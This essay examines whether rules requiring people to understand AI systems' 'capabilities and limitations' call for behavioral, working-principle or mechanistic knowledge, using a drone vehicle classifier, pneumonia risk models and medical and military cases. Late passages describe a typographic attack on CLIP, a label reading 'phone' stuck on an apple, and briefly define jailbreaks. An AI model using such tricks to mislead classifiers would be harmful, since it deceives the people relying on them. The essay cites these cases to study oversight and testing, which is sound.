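# Behavioral and mechanistic understanding in duties to understand AI systems

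## What a duty to understand an AI system could mean

Rules on the use of artificial intelligence often require people to understand the "capabilities and limitations" of the systems they work with. Military doctrine uses this phrase, and civilian law uses similar wording. For example, states that endorse the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* undertake to train their personnel to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". Such a rule creates a duty to understand, meaning an obligation to understand an AI system that one uses, authorizes or oversees.

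Such a rule usually doesn't specify what kind of knowledge would satisfy it. The word "limitations", for example, can cover two kinds. One is how the system performs, such as "It misses vehicles in fog", which anyone can learn by watching enough trials in fog. The other is how the system arrives at its answers, such as "It finds vehicles by their shadows". A person can know a great deal of one kind and nothing of the other.

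### Who holds the duty

In the Declaration, the duty covers personnel who "use or approve the use" of military AI, which includes both operators and the commanders who decide to send a system out. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also regulates the training of operators and commanders, in a passage that adds a system's "functioning" to its capabilities and limitations. Civilian law uses different roles. EU law distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems. An overseer's job is to monitor a system in use and intervene when needed, which in military use often falls to the operator.

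A deployer is often an organisation, and organisations do not understand things the way people do. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects errors in individual patients' reports, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. Developers analyse the system's behavior over many cases and may retrain it. If the law requires the hospital to understand this system, it is not obvious which of these people has to know what.

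A duty to understand requires more than a human with a stop button because, according to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer can intervene only with both the understanding to recognise that something needs doing and the control to do it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that overseers must stay motivated and attentive. Much existing oversight meets none of these conditions. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that a person who understands nothing about a system's output can still approve or reject it. Its example is a coding agent that asks its user to allow or deny a command when the user cannot realistically assess the consequences in the time available. A duty to understand rules out this kind of approval without understanding. It is less specific about what should replace it, although the Declaration states that users should be able to make judgments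 that fit the context and should be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

### Written programs and trained models

The gap between knowing what a system does and knowing how it does it is easier to close with conventional software. Suppose an army wants a program to mark military vehicles in drone video. A programmer might write a rule: mark any object that is longer than six metres, warmer than the ground around it and moving. The rule would work badly, but anyone who read it could explain why the program had marked a bus. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical paper on explainable AI (XAI), treats classical computer systems as relatively transparent. They are only relatively transparent because large programs are too long for one person to read, but somebody wrote each line for a reason and can in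 principle be asked about it.

Nobody writes the rules of a trained model. Engineers instead build a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. They show it images with the correct answers attached, measure how wrong its own answers are, and let an algorithm nudge every weight in the direction that reduces the error. After very many rounds the network marks vehicles rather well. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, writes the quantity that training reduces as

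$$R_P(\hat f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[L(\hat f(X),Y)\big]$$

Here $X$ is an image, $Y$ the correct answer, $\hat f(X)$ the network's answer, and $L$ a penalty that grows with the error. The risk $R_P$ is the average penalty over images drawn from $P$, the range of conditions the training images represent.

Two features of this formula matter for any duty to understand. It scores only the network's answers, so a network can score well however it reaches them, including in ways no engineer had in mind. It also averages over $P$, so a network with a low risk should do well on new images from the same source but may do poorly on images from elsewhere. Engineers call a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use a distribution shift, and war reliably produces such shifts.

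The people who build a network know exactly how it learned, but that does not tell them what it learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, begins its account with this contrast. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) also distinguishes training, which is transparent enough that students in a first course program it themselves, from the finished network, which is opaque.

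Deep networks are opaque even though nothing in them is hidden. Anyone who has the network's file can print out every weight and could repeat every multiplication by hand, though it would take several lifetimes. Duede grants that deep networks are fully transparent in this mathematical sense, but contrasts them with a simple linear regression. In a regression that predicts fuel use from a vehicle's length and mass, each coefficient relates to something in the world, such as how much an extra metre of length adds to the predicted fuel use. A weight deep inside the vehicle classifier connects two intermediate results that need not correspond to anything people have a word for, so the weights cannot be read as reasons for the classification.

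Philosophers distinguish several levels of understanding, and Duede takes two of them from Kathleen Creel. A model is algorithmically transparent if someone can establish which high-level rules turn its inputs into outputs, and structurally transparent if it is clear how the code or the weights carry out those rules. A trained network is transparent in neither sense. Paul Humphreys calls this condition "representational opacity", and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) identifies two complaints in it, that people know little about how a network constructs its model of the data and that the resulting representation is itself hard to read.

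Duede goes further and holds that nobody can know which algorithm a deep network implements, because the algorithm developed on its own during training. That conclusion seems hasty, since people may still be able to recover an algorithm that no one designed, much as biologists work out organs that no one designed. Researchers in interpretability, which tries to explain a model's outputs by its internal computations, hope to do this. As Barez and colleagues mention, they have one advantage over biologists, because they can observe and alter any internal state of a network at will. They have had some success. In 2014, for example, Zeiler and Fergus found that early layers of image networks respond to edges and deeper layers to increasingly complex patterns. But as *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) maintains, general knowledge of a network's structure explains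 neither a specific decision nor the computation behind it. An opaque model, then, is one whose numbers people can inspect but cannot read as reasons or steps that they could follow. This kind of opacity can lessen as methods improve.

### Two officers and an engineer

Suppose now that the army has its classifier, a neural network that draws a box around each military vehicle it detects in drone video. Three people claim to understand it. (The figures that follow are invented.)

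The first is an officer who has a table of the system's test results. Before the system entered service, a test team flew it over known vehicles and recorded its hits and misses by weather, range and terrain. She knows that it marks 95 of every 100 military vehicles in clear weather, over open ground and at under a kilometre, but only 60 of every 100 in light rain at two kilometres. She also knows that it wrongly marks 2 of every 100 civilian trucks. She has **behavioral understanding**, which means she knows under which conditions the system succeeds or fails, how often, and in what ways.

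Her knowledge lets her predict how often the system will mistake civilian trucks for military vehicles. If civilian trucks on a certain road outnumber military vehicles by fifty to one, then for each military vehicle the system will make 0.95 correct marks on average and one false one (50 × 0.02). Slightly more than half of its marks on that road will be on civilian trucks, even in the conditions where it performs best. An officer who had only heard that the system was "95 per cent accurate" would not know this. The first officer also knows that the system will miss four in ten vehicles in light rain at two kilometres. But she can't say what will happen if the enemy drapes its vehicles in camouflage nets, because the test team never tried that.

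A second officer has no table, but he knows that the classifier relies on a vehicle's outline and shadow. He has **knowledge of the working principle**, which means he knows roughly what cues, data and rules the system relies on but cannot trace its computations. He can partly answer the question about the nets. A net that breaks up the outline should make the system perform worse, and an overcast sky that removes the shadow should make it perform worse still. But he cannot put a number on either effect, so he cannot tell a commander whether the system will miss one netted vehicle in ten or nine in ten.

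A user may know a detector's working principle, such as its reliance on shadows, without anyone having examined the network's internals. Someone may have simply painted the shadows out of a few hundred test images and found that most of the detection boxes disappeared. Barez and colleagues similarly classify methods that score the influence of each part of the input as showing which inputs matter but not the computations that link them to outputs. Knowledge of the working principle is therefore partly behavioral and partly mechanistic, and people who argue over whether users must know "how it works" often mean this knowledge rather than the network's arithmetic.

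This knowledge can also be wrong without anyone noticing. If most of the training images of military vehicles came from a sandy exercise ground, where each vehicle left tracks, one network might learn to recognise outlines and another to recognise tracks. Both could produce the same table of results on test images from the same ground. Barez and colleagues make it a main objection to relying on behavior alone that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one using robust features and the other brittle shortcuts. The second officer's explanation about outlines would seem to fit both networks until enemy vehicles drove on a paved road, where they left no tracks.

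The third person is an engineer who can trace which internal features produced a given detection. A feature here is a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to something in the image, such as a straight edge or a dark patch beside a bright one. She has **mechanistic understanding**, which means she knows which internal computations turn the system's inputs into its outputs. Barez and colleagues require work of this kind to deal with the network's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. Finding that a layer carries information about shadows is not enough, because the network may never use it. The engineer has to switch the shadow feature off, or replace its activity with activity recorded from another image, and see whether the box disappears. Even then, according to the survey, showing that an intervention changes a behavior is a much weaker result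 than identifying the mechanism behind it.

If the system has boxed a farmer's water tank, she can look at the frame and explain why. The tank's rim activated a feature that normally responds to turrets, and this, together with the long evening shadow, led to the error. But she cannot say how many water tanks the system will box over the next month, because that depends on how many tanks there are, how they stand and when the drones fly. To find out, she would have to go and count, and she would end up with a table like the first officer's.

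None of the three kinds of knowledge includes the others, and each comes in degrees. For example, the table may have eight rows or eight thousand, and the engineer may have traced one feature or most of the network.

### Explaining one output

Discussions of "explainable AI" tend to blur the difference between explaining a single output and understanding the system. The engineer's account of the water tank explained one output. Even many such explanations would not necessarily give her an understanding of the system, just as a full account of one road accident doesn't tell a driver how a car handles on ice. The first officer, conversely, understands the system in a perfectly good sense but cannot explain any of the boxes it has drawn.

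Which of the two a person needs depends on what they have to decide. A commander deciding whether to use the classifier in a mountain valley in winter needs to know about the system. An operator with a few seconds to accept or dismiss one box might prefer an explanation of that box. Duede gives a reason to want one: when someone bases a high-stakes decision on an opaque model's output, their inability to explain why the model gave that output rather than another can raise reasonable doubt about whether the decision was justified. Yet the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* refers to the capabilities and limitations of systems. On a plain reading, software that gave a reason for every box would not by itself fulfil that duty, however good the reasons were.

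The person who holds the duty must also be able to understand the explanation. According to *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, an account of a network's mechanism can reveal its inner workings without helping the listener understand them, because following the account takes technical skill and what a network computes often doesn't match intuitive human concepts. The engineer might give the operator a complete and correct trace of the water-tank error without changing what the operator does next.

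The vehicle classifier is an easy case because it has one task, and a test team can list most of the conditions that matter to it, such as weather and range. Armies, hospitals and companies increasingly want to use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models accept almost any request, so no one can make a similar list for them. This makes the ambiguity in "capabilities and limitations" a practical problem. Which kind of understanding do the existing duties require, and which kind can anyone actually have of a frontier model? A duty might require knowledge that nobody has, in which case either no one may lawfully use the model or the duty means less than its words suggest.

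## The case that knowing when a system succeeds and fails is enough

The officer with the test table can't explain any of the boxes the classifier draws. On one view, she may still understand the classifier as well as any duty should require, if her table is good enough. People who hold this view accept that the engineer's knowledge has some use. Some claim only that people who use or oversee a system don't need that knowledge. Others make the stronger claim that a system may go into service even if nobody has it.

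### What the table must contain

At its strongest, the position is quite demanding. For each context in which someone means to use a system, that person must know:

1. how often the system fails there;
2. in what ways it fails, and how much harm each kind of failure does;
3. where the tested contexts end;
4. which signs would show that the system has left them.

The failure rate has to be specific to a context because an overall rate depends on the mix of contexts. If $r_c$ is the share of military vehicles that the classifier finds in context $c$, and $w_c$ is the share of all vehicles that appear in that context, then the overall share it finds is

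$$r=\sum_c w_c\, r_c$$

Suppose nine in ten of the test vehicles stood in clear weather at close range, where the classifier finds 95 per cent of them, and the rest stood in light rain at two kilometres, where it finds 60 per cent. Overall it finds 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 91.5 per cent. In a wet autumn, with two vehicles in ten in the first context and eight in the second, it finds 67 per cent. The classifier has not changed, but an officer who knew only the 91.5 per cent figure would expect to miss fewer than one vehicle in ten and would miss one in three.

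The kinds of failure matter because an error rate counts a missed tank and a wrongly marked ambulance equally. The boundary matters because every table leaves some conditions untested. The test team never tried camouflage nets, for example, and the officer must know that. Knowing the boundary is of little use to an operator who can't tell when the drone has crossed it, so the operator also needs to know the signs, such as snow on the ground, a new camera on the drone, or a sudden doubling in the number of marks per hour.

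### Treatments without mechanisms

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Few people would call this irresponsible, which suggests that good evidence that a treatment works is enough to justify prescribing it. Testing an opaque model on cases with known answers provides the same type of evidence. By this argument, a doctor may rely on the model for the uses in which it passed, without knowing how it computes.

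Medical history also gives reason to be wary of plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those people developed more lung cancer and died more often than the control group. Someone who insists on an explanation may likewise choose a less accurate model because its explanation is convincing, and patients will be harmed as a result.

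This second part of the argument proves less than it seems to, because the surgeons' mistake was to act on an untested theory, whereas the engineer tests hers when she switches off the classifier's shadow feature. The history of medicine is a good reason to put trials before explanations, but not to think that a tested explanation would be worthless.

A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was accurate, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But a hospital that used the same scores to decide who could safely go home would have sent away some of the people most in need of treatment. A defender of testing can answer this apparent counterexample without requiring anyone to understand the model's workings, because the model had passed a test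 of predicting deaths under standard care and nobody had tested it for deciding who could go home. Regulators approve drugs for particular conditions, and a hospital could limit a model to particular decisions in the same way. The "context" in the list above would then have to include the decision based on the model's output.

The comparison with drugs has limits. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new information. This weakens the comparison for systems that keep learning or whose provider keeps replacing them, since each change makes old test results less relevant, but not for a network whose weights stay fixed. They add that how aspirin works is a natural fact, while how an algorithm works "depends on us". A doctor in 1950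 could not choose an aspirin with a known mechanism, but a hospital can sometimes choose a simpler model, and then it has to weigh any loss of accuracy against the gain in understanding.

### Reliability without inspection

A theory of knowledge called reliabilism gives the medical argument a more general basis. According to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain that process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this to computer simulations, which run through far too many steps for a person to access and check. If justification required checking the steps, nobody would be justified in believing any large simulation. They conclude that the justification must come from outside the computation. Under their view, **computational reliabilism**, researchers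 are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. In symbols, their account of what reliability adds is roughly

$$P(T_2\mid R) > P(T_2\mid T_1,\neg R)$$

Here $R$ means that the simulation is reliable, $T_1$ that the first set of results is trustworthy, and $T_2$ that the next set is. An unreliable simulation may produce one good set of results by luck, but that gives little reason to expect another. In Goldman's example, a good espresso tomorrow is more likely if today's good espresso came from a reliable machine than if a bad machine produced it by luck.

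Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence for reliability. Developers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can build several different models and see whether the same result recurs, which is called robustness analysis. They can look at how similar methods have succeeded and failed in the past. They can also rely on experts, although expert judgement alone is rather weak evidence.

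Goldman's original theory would be too lenient for a duty to understand. If the vehicle classifier is reliable, an operator who has never seen a test result could be justified in believing its marks, but he would not understand the system. Durán and Formanek add the requirement that people who trust a checking procedure must have reasons for thinking it reliable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* builds on their theory and argues that people who depend on a computational system likewise may not simply assume that its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. On this reading, the duty is to have assessed the evidence that the system is reliable.

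Part of this evidence is missing for a trained network. A simulation carries out equations that scientists wrote down, so developers can verify the program against them, but no one has written the equations for recognising a tank. Robustness analysis is also less informative. Five networks trained on images from the same sandy exercise ground may give the same answers because all five learned to detect tracks. The experts Durán and Formanek have in mind include physicists who know the theory behind a simulation, which is close to knowing the working principle. Durán later extended computational reliabilism to a broader range of algorithms. For the vehicle classifier, however, most of the evidence would come from validation and the track record.

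Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. In their example, an opaque system calculates doses of chemotherapy, and the staff are justified in believing its results because it has usually been right and has the right evidence behind it. They also argue that transparency doesn't solve the problem, because if a second algorithm explains the first, the staff need a reason to trust the second, which is also opaque. This is a good objection to software that produces a heatmap the user must take on trust, but it is weaker when an engineer checks an explanation by intervening on the network.

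Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency is not entirely consistent. They call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable, and Véliz and colleagues ask how this fits with the claim that reliability doesn't require transparency. In their reply, *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma present computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency that doesn't require "opening" the algorithm. They also allow kinds of evidence beyond the original four. The most defensible version of their position would treat transparency as one of these additions, useful where available, and drop the word "necessary".

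Believing an output is different from deciding how to act on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction, and both put safety first. Similarly, a commander who justifiably believes that a box contains a military vehicle has not yet decided whether to attack it. Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors must at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure, and must understand the input data and its quality. Neither requires knowledge of the network's computations, but both require more than a table of error rates, and understanding the input data would help a user notice when conditions have changed.

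### The comparison with human deciders

Human decision-making is opaque too. Nobody can inspect the process in a radiologist's brain that leads her to call a shadow a tumour, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones that moved her. Hospitals rely on her anyway if her record is good. It would be a double standard to demand that the workings of a machine with an equally good record be open to inspection. Durán and Jongsma report that Zerilli and colleagues reject two assumptions behind that demand: that medical AI must meet higher standards of transparency than human decision-makers do, and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions.

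The argument works against banning opaque models simply for being opaque. It is less clear that it supports relying on behavioral understanding alone, because people expect more than a good record from human decision-makers. A radiologist who misses a tumour has to explain herself, and a lieutenant who fires on a bus has to answer questions about what he saw. Their answers may be unreliable, but colleagues can compare them with the evidence and retrain or dismiss the person. Equal treatment might therefore require some account of the machine's individual decisions too, which the first officer's table doesn't provide.

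People also already know a lot about how other people behave. A commander knows without running a test that a tired sentry makes more mistakes and that a frightened one may shoot too early. He has no such background knowledge of a neural network, and its mistakes may not resemble a sentry's. Someone who thinks behavioral understanding is enough can accept this and conclude that machines need more testing than people do. This would set a higher standard for machines, but it would still require only evidence about their behavior.

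Durán and Jongsma also draw a comparison with MRI scanners, which doctors take responsibility for using without fully understanding how they work. But physicists and engineers do understand how the scanners work. The example supports the claim that users can do without such knowledge, but it doesn't establish whether everyone can.

### Weapons and combat dogs

The military version of the position starts from the autonomous weapons now in use, most of which contain little or no AI, as Wood (2024) notes in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the radio signals of radar stations and jammers. Close-in defence systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, judge threats mainly by speed and heading. A soldier who can reliably predict how such a weapon will behave where he plans to use it can use it responsibly without needing to explain its "actions". Knowing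 when it will work and when it won't, and acting on that knowledge, "will suffice for the ethical and legal use of these systems".

That sentence does not support the use of opaque models, because it concerns simple weapons. Anyone who has trained with an anti-radiation missile knows that it follows radio emissions, and knowing this working principle probably helps them predict what the missile will do near an unfamiliar transmitter.

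Wood compares opaque AI systems to animals. A handler can't see how a combat dog's mind works, but after long training together can predict what the dog will do and recognise situations in which it may misbehave. An animal psychologist could explain more about why dogs act as they do but would predict this dog's behaviour less well. Wood and his wife can tell apart at least six ways their own dog sniffs, which a stranger couldn't do even with a description. Wood argues that if soldiers may responsibly take such an animal into combat, they may also take an opaque system that has been extensively trained and tested and has a dedicated handler who knows it well.

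Wood doubts that explanations would help much in the field. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody is there to read them. A human overseer may have only seconds, which may be too little time for a long explanation, and a short one may omit the factor that matters. Explanations can also mislead. Wood cites a system that produced nearly identical heatmaps for the claims that a photograph showed a Siberian husky and that it showed a transverse flute. He also warns that armies may treat explainability as a formality and neglect the training of handlers. He considers explanations very valuable for designers and for engineers who investigate malfunctions.

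The dog analogy is weaker when it comes to anticipating failure, which matters most. A dog that is about to misbehave often shows it, and people have lived with dogs long enough to read the signs. The classifier draws the same box around a tank and a water tank. Unless the system produces some signal that varies with its reliability, a handler could spend years with it and have nothing to learn from. As Wood stresses, a handler's knowledge is also partly tacit, so the handler can't simply write it into a table for a replacement. Such knowledge may be better than the four items above in some respects, but an army would find it harder to audit. Medical writers are more cautious about machines that act alone. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling,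 though not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### The tracing condition

Wood leaves aside the debate on meaningful human control, the principle that people must keep a morally significant kind of control over autonomous systems. An influential account of it by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) includes a **tracing condition**, which requires a human to understand the system's capabilities and the possible effects of its use. Supporters of the behavioral reading can cite this condition in support, because "capabilities" and "effects" refer to what a system can do and what happens in the world, not to its internal computations.

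But the condition covers possible effects, and a table records only observed ones. The classifier might mark every vehicle under a camouflage net as a civilian truck, or every net in the valley as a tank. Both are possible effects of using it there, and the first officer can't tell which to expect. She could still satisfy the condition by keeping the drone away from places with nets, which would rule out those effects. The tracing condition is therefore compatible with behavioral understanding if the user stays within tested contexts, but it doesn't show that such understanding is enough outside them. The term "capabilities" is also as ambiguous here as it is in the military texts.

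### Staying within the tested conditions

All these arguments depend on a track record, and a track record justifies trust only in conditions like those that produced it. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how severe a patient's cancer is. It has learned that patients from a certain postcode, near a toxic factory, tend to have more serious cancers. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, so the algorithm, which was reliable and has not changed, now overestimates the danger for patients who live there. Reliability can also vary between places. Durán and Jongsma mention that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

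Defenders of this position reply that users should restrict a system to the conditions in which it passed its tests, watch for departures from those conditions, and stop using it or test it again when they find one. The third and fourth items on the list serve this purpose. Engineers already treat bridges this way when they post a weight limit and inspect for cracks.

The reply holds only if someone can detect a departure in time. This often means comparing the system's outputs with the correct answers, which may never be known. As Véliz and colleagues observe, if a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have become dangerous, nothing about the patient afterwards reveals the mistake, and only a randomised trial could reveal the pattern. An army that destroys a vehicle from the air may never learn what it was. Rare failures are even harder to detect, because a tester may need a very large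 number of trials to see one.

The argument also depends on users being free to stop using the system. A hospital can go back to its radiologists if it still employs enough of them. A commander whose unit depends on the classifier may be attacked on the first day of snow, when the honest advice would be to switch it off. An enemy who learns which conditions the classifier was tested in will also try to fight outside them, a problem hospitals don't face when looking for tumours.

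Above all, someone has to know which differences between conditions matter. Durán and Formanek hold that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. But whether two situations are similar enough depends on what the system responds to. A paved road may be similar enough to the exercise ground for a classifier that relies on outlines, but not for one that relies on tracks. The first officer could find out which classifier she has by flying the drone over a few vehicles on a paved road, but she would need some reason to think of testing it there.

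## The case that someone must know how the system computes

An engineer who had traced the classifier's computations could give her that reason. If the engineer found that the boxes depend on a feature that responds to vehicle tracks, a paved road would be the obvious place to test next.

People who doubt that behavioral understanding is enough make one of two claims. The **strong claim** is that the overseer must know how the system computes, so the officer would have to know what the engineer knows. The **weak claim** is that someone responsible for the system must know this, perhaps an engineer at the company that built it, and that the overseer may rely on that person. Under the weak claim, the officer needs to know only what is in her table. The weak claim conflicts only with the view that a system may go into service when nobody knows how it works.

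### Who holds which claim

Hardly anyone defends the strong claim outright. Kästner and Crook (2024) come closest in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They argue that the human overseers required by Article 14 of the EU's AI Act need a detailed understanding of the system's "overall functional organisation" to do their tasks, meaning which working parts formed inside the network during training, what each part does and how the parts interact. Taken literally, this would require radiologists who oversee AI systems to become neural network researchers. But Kästner and Crook also say that such research takes a great deal of technical skill, money and time, and that laypeople often trust a technology because they believe that "someone, somewhere understands the system deeply". The weak claim is therefore the more plausible reading of their paper. *Mechanistic Interpretability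 Needs Philosophy* (2025) also treats explaining systems to theorists and explaining them to non-specialists as different goals, and places research on mechanisms under the first.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants developers to build models that people can read, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but many may not know it is left out, and a judge who could read the model would see this at once. Here the user needs the knowledge, as in the strong claim. But the judge needs only a list of what goes into the score, which is knowledge of the working principle. Also, COMPAS is opaque only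 because its owner keeps it secret, so publishing it would solve the problem.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applies the weak claim to humanity as a whole. He considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how very powerful systems work. He doesn't ask every user to know, and for now he opposes a legal requirement to examine models' internals, because it isn't clear what the law should tell companies to do.

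Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, argues that scientists, programmers and the public are right to want transparency and should look for whichever form suits their purpose, but she assigns no duty to anyone. The forms she describes are knowledge of a program's algorithm, knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and **run transparency**, which is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on particular hardware and data.

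### Right answers for reasons that don't last

The case of the asthma patients, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), comes from a large mid-1990s research project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted factors. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

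Another method in the comparison was less accurate but produced written rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real and resulted from the intensive care these patients had received. Nobody saw this rule in the neural networks, but the researchers inferred that networks trained on such records must have learned it too.

The accuracy figures could not have warned them. The patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so the asthma rule made the predictions better. In effect the networks estimated

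$$P(\text{death}\mid x,\ \text{usual care})$$

where $x$ is what the hospital knows about the patient. A doctor who is thinking of sending the patient home needs a different quantity:

$$P(\text{death}\mid x,\ \text{sent home})$$

For a patient with asthma the two are far apart, and a high AUC is evidence only about the first.

A defender of testing can again reply that nobody had tested the networks for that decision, but testing them directly would mean sending some asthma patients home and counting the deaths. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care to collect better data. If hospitals could use a model only for decisions on which someone had tested it directly, they could not have used these networks for their intended purpose.

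The project rejected the neural networks, although the researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthma patients. They worried that the networks had learned other rules that no one had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy is protective. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same thing about asthma, but as a single weight that the researchers could set to zero or reverse.

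Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They trained a model of the form

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $y$ is whether the patient died, $g$ turns the predicted probability into a score, and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the score, and each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of facts. The model had 56 such terms, and a doctor could view them all as graphs. On 4,352 patients not used to train it, its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a common opaque method.

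When they read the graphs, they found the asthma rule again. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had missed. They suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, got treatment earlier or got more of it. The curve for heart rate looked odd, and the dataset turned out to have no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

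The case is convincing evidence that accuracy figures are not enough, but weaker evidence that someone must trace a network's computations. The researchers could have switched "asthma" from no to yes for each patient and watched the neural network's predicted risk fall. They could have tested each of the 46 facts this way, and even all 1,035 pairs, though the number of combinations rises to 15,180 for three facts. This would have given them knowledge of the working principle without looking at the weights.

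Someone reading the model also had to know medicine and where the hospital sent its patients to recognize that the asthma rule was dangerous. Caruana and colleagues warn that readers will be tempted to treat the correlations in their graphs as causes. Creel makes a similar point about risk scores in criminal justice. If the police arrest some groups more often for the same crimes, nobody can find the resulting bias by reading the algorithm or the code, because one has to know how the data came about. Whoever has to understand such a system must therefore also understand its data.

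Rudin cites another shortcut, which Zech and colleagues found in their network for reading chest x-rays. The network was responding to the word "portable", which showed the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. A hospital that bought new machines could have made such a network worse overnight. Zech and colleagues noticed the shortcut in an opaque model, although Rudin may be right that it would never have gone unnoticed in a readable one.

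### Conditions nobody has tested

Kästner and Crook argue that testers cannot cover every input a system may meet, so someone has to know how it works to anticipate what it will do with new ones. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. If someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability tests could not have predicted this. A heatmap would have shown that the label mattered, but not why CLIP classified the image by the label instead of the apple. Researchers who studied the network's internals found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

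Ordinary tests would have missed this, but an unusual test, requiring only a pen and an apple, would have found it. Knowing about the internal units gives a reason to try that test and suggests others, such as a truck with "ambulance" painted on its side. Knowledge of the mechanism is therefore a good source of hypotheses about untested conditions. It isn't the only source, since the second officer, who knew that the classifier relied on outlines and shadows, could also form a hypothesis about camouflage nets.

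For models that hold conversations, the number of possible inputs is much larger. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", which are inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Amodei writes that people can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it, and he hopes that developers who could see inside a model might systematically block all jailbreaks. This would be an advantage over testing, but it depends on future methods.

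### Finding and repairing the fault

During the California wildfires of 2018, Google showed air quality ratings from a company called BreezoMeter that described the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin writes that we will never find out why, because the company's model is secret. Users could see that the system had failed, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the same fault would recur in the next fire.

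Mechanistic understanding matters mainly for diagnosing faults rather than detecting them. One of Creel's examples shows this, although she uses it to make a different point. Cosmologists ran the same calculation with two standard software packages and got different results, which exposed coding errors that the field had not known about. The comparison required no knowledge of the code, but somebody had to find the errors in the programs to correct them. Creel also mentions telescopes on high-altitude balloons, where cosmic rays can flip single bits in the computer's memory. An expert who knew the algorithm perfectly would not find that fault without knowing about the hardware.

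Rudin worked on a project that predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team gained far more by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and trying again. She concludes that readable models can end up more accurate.

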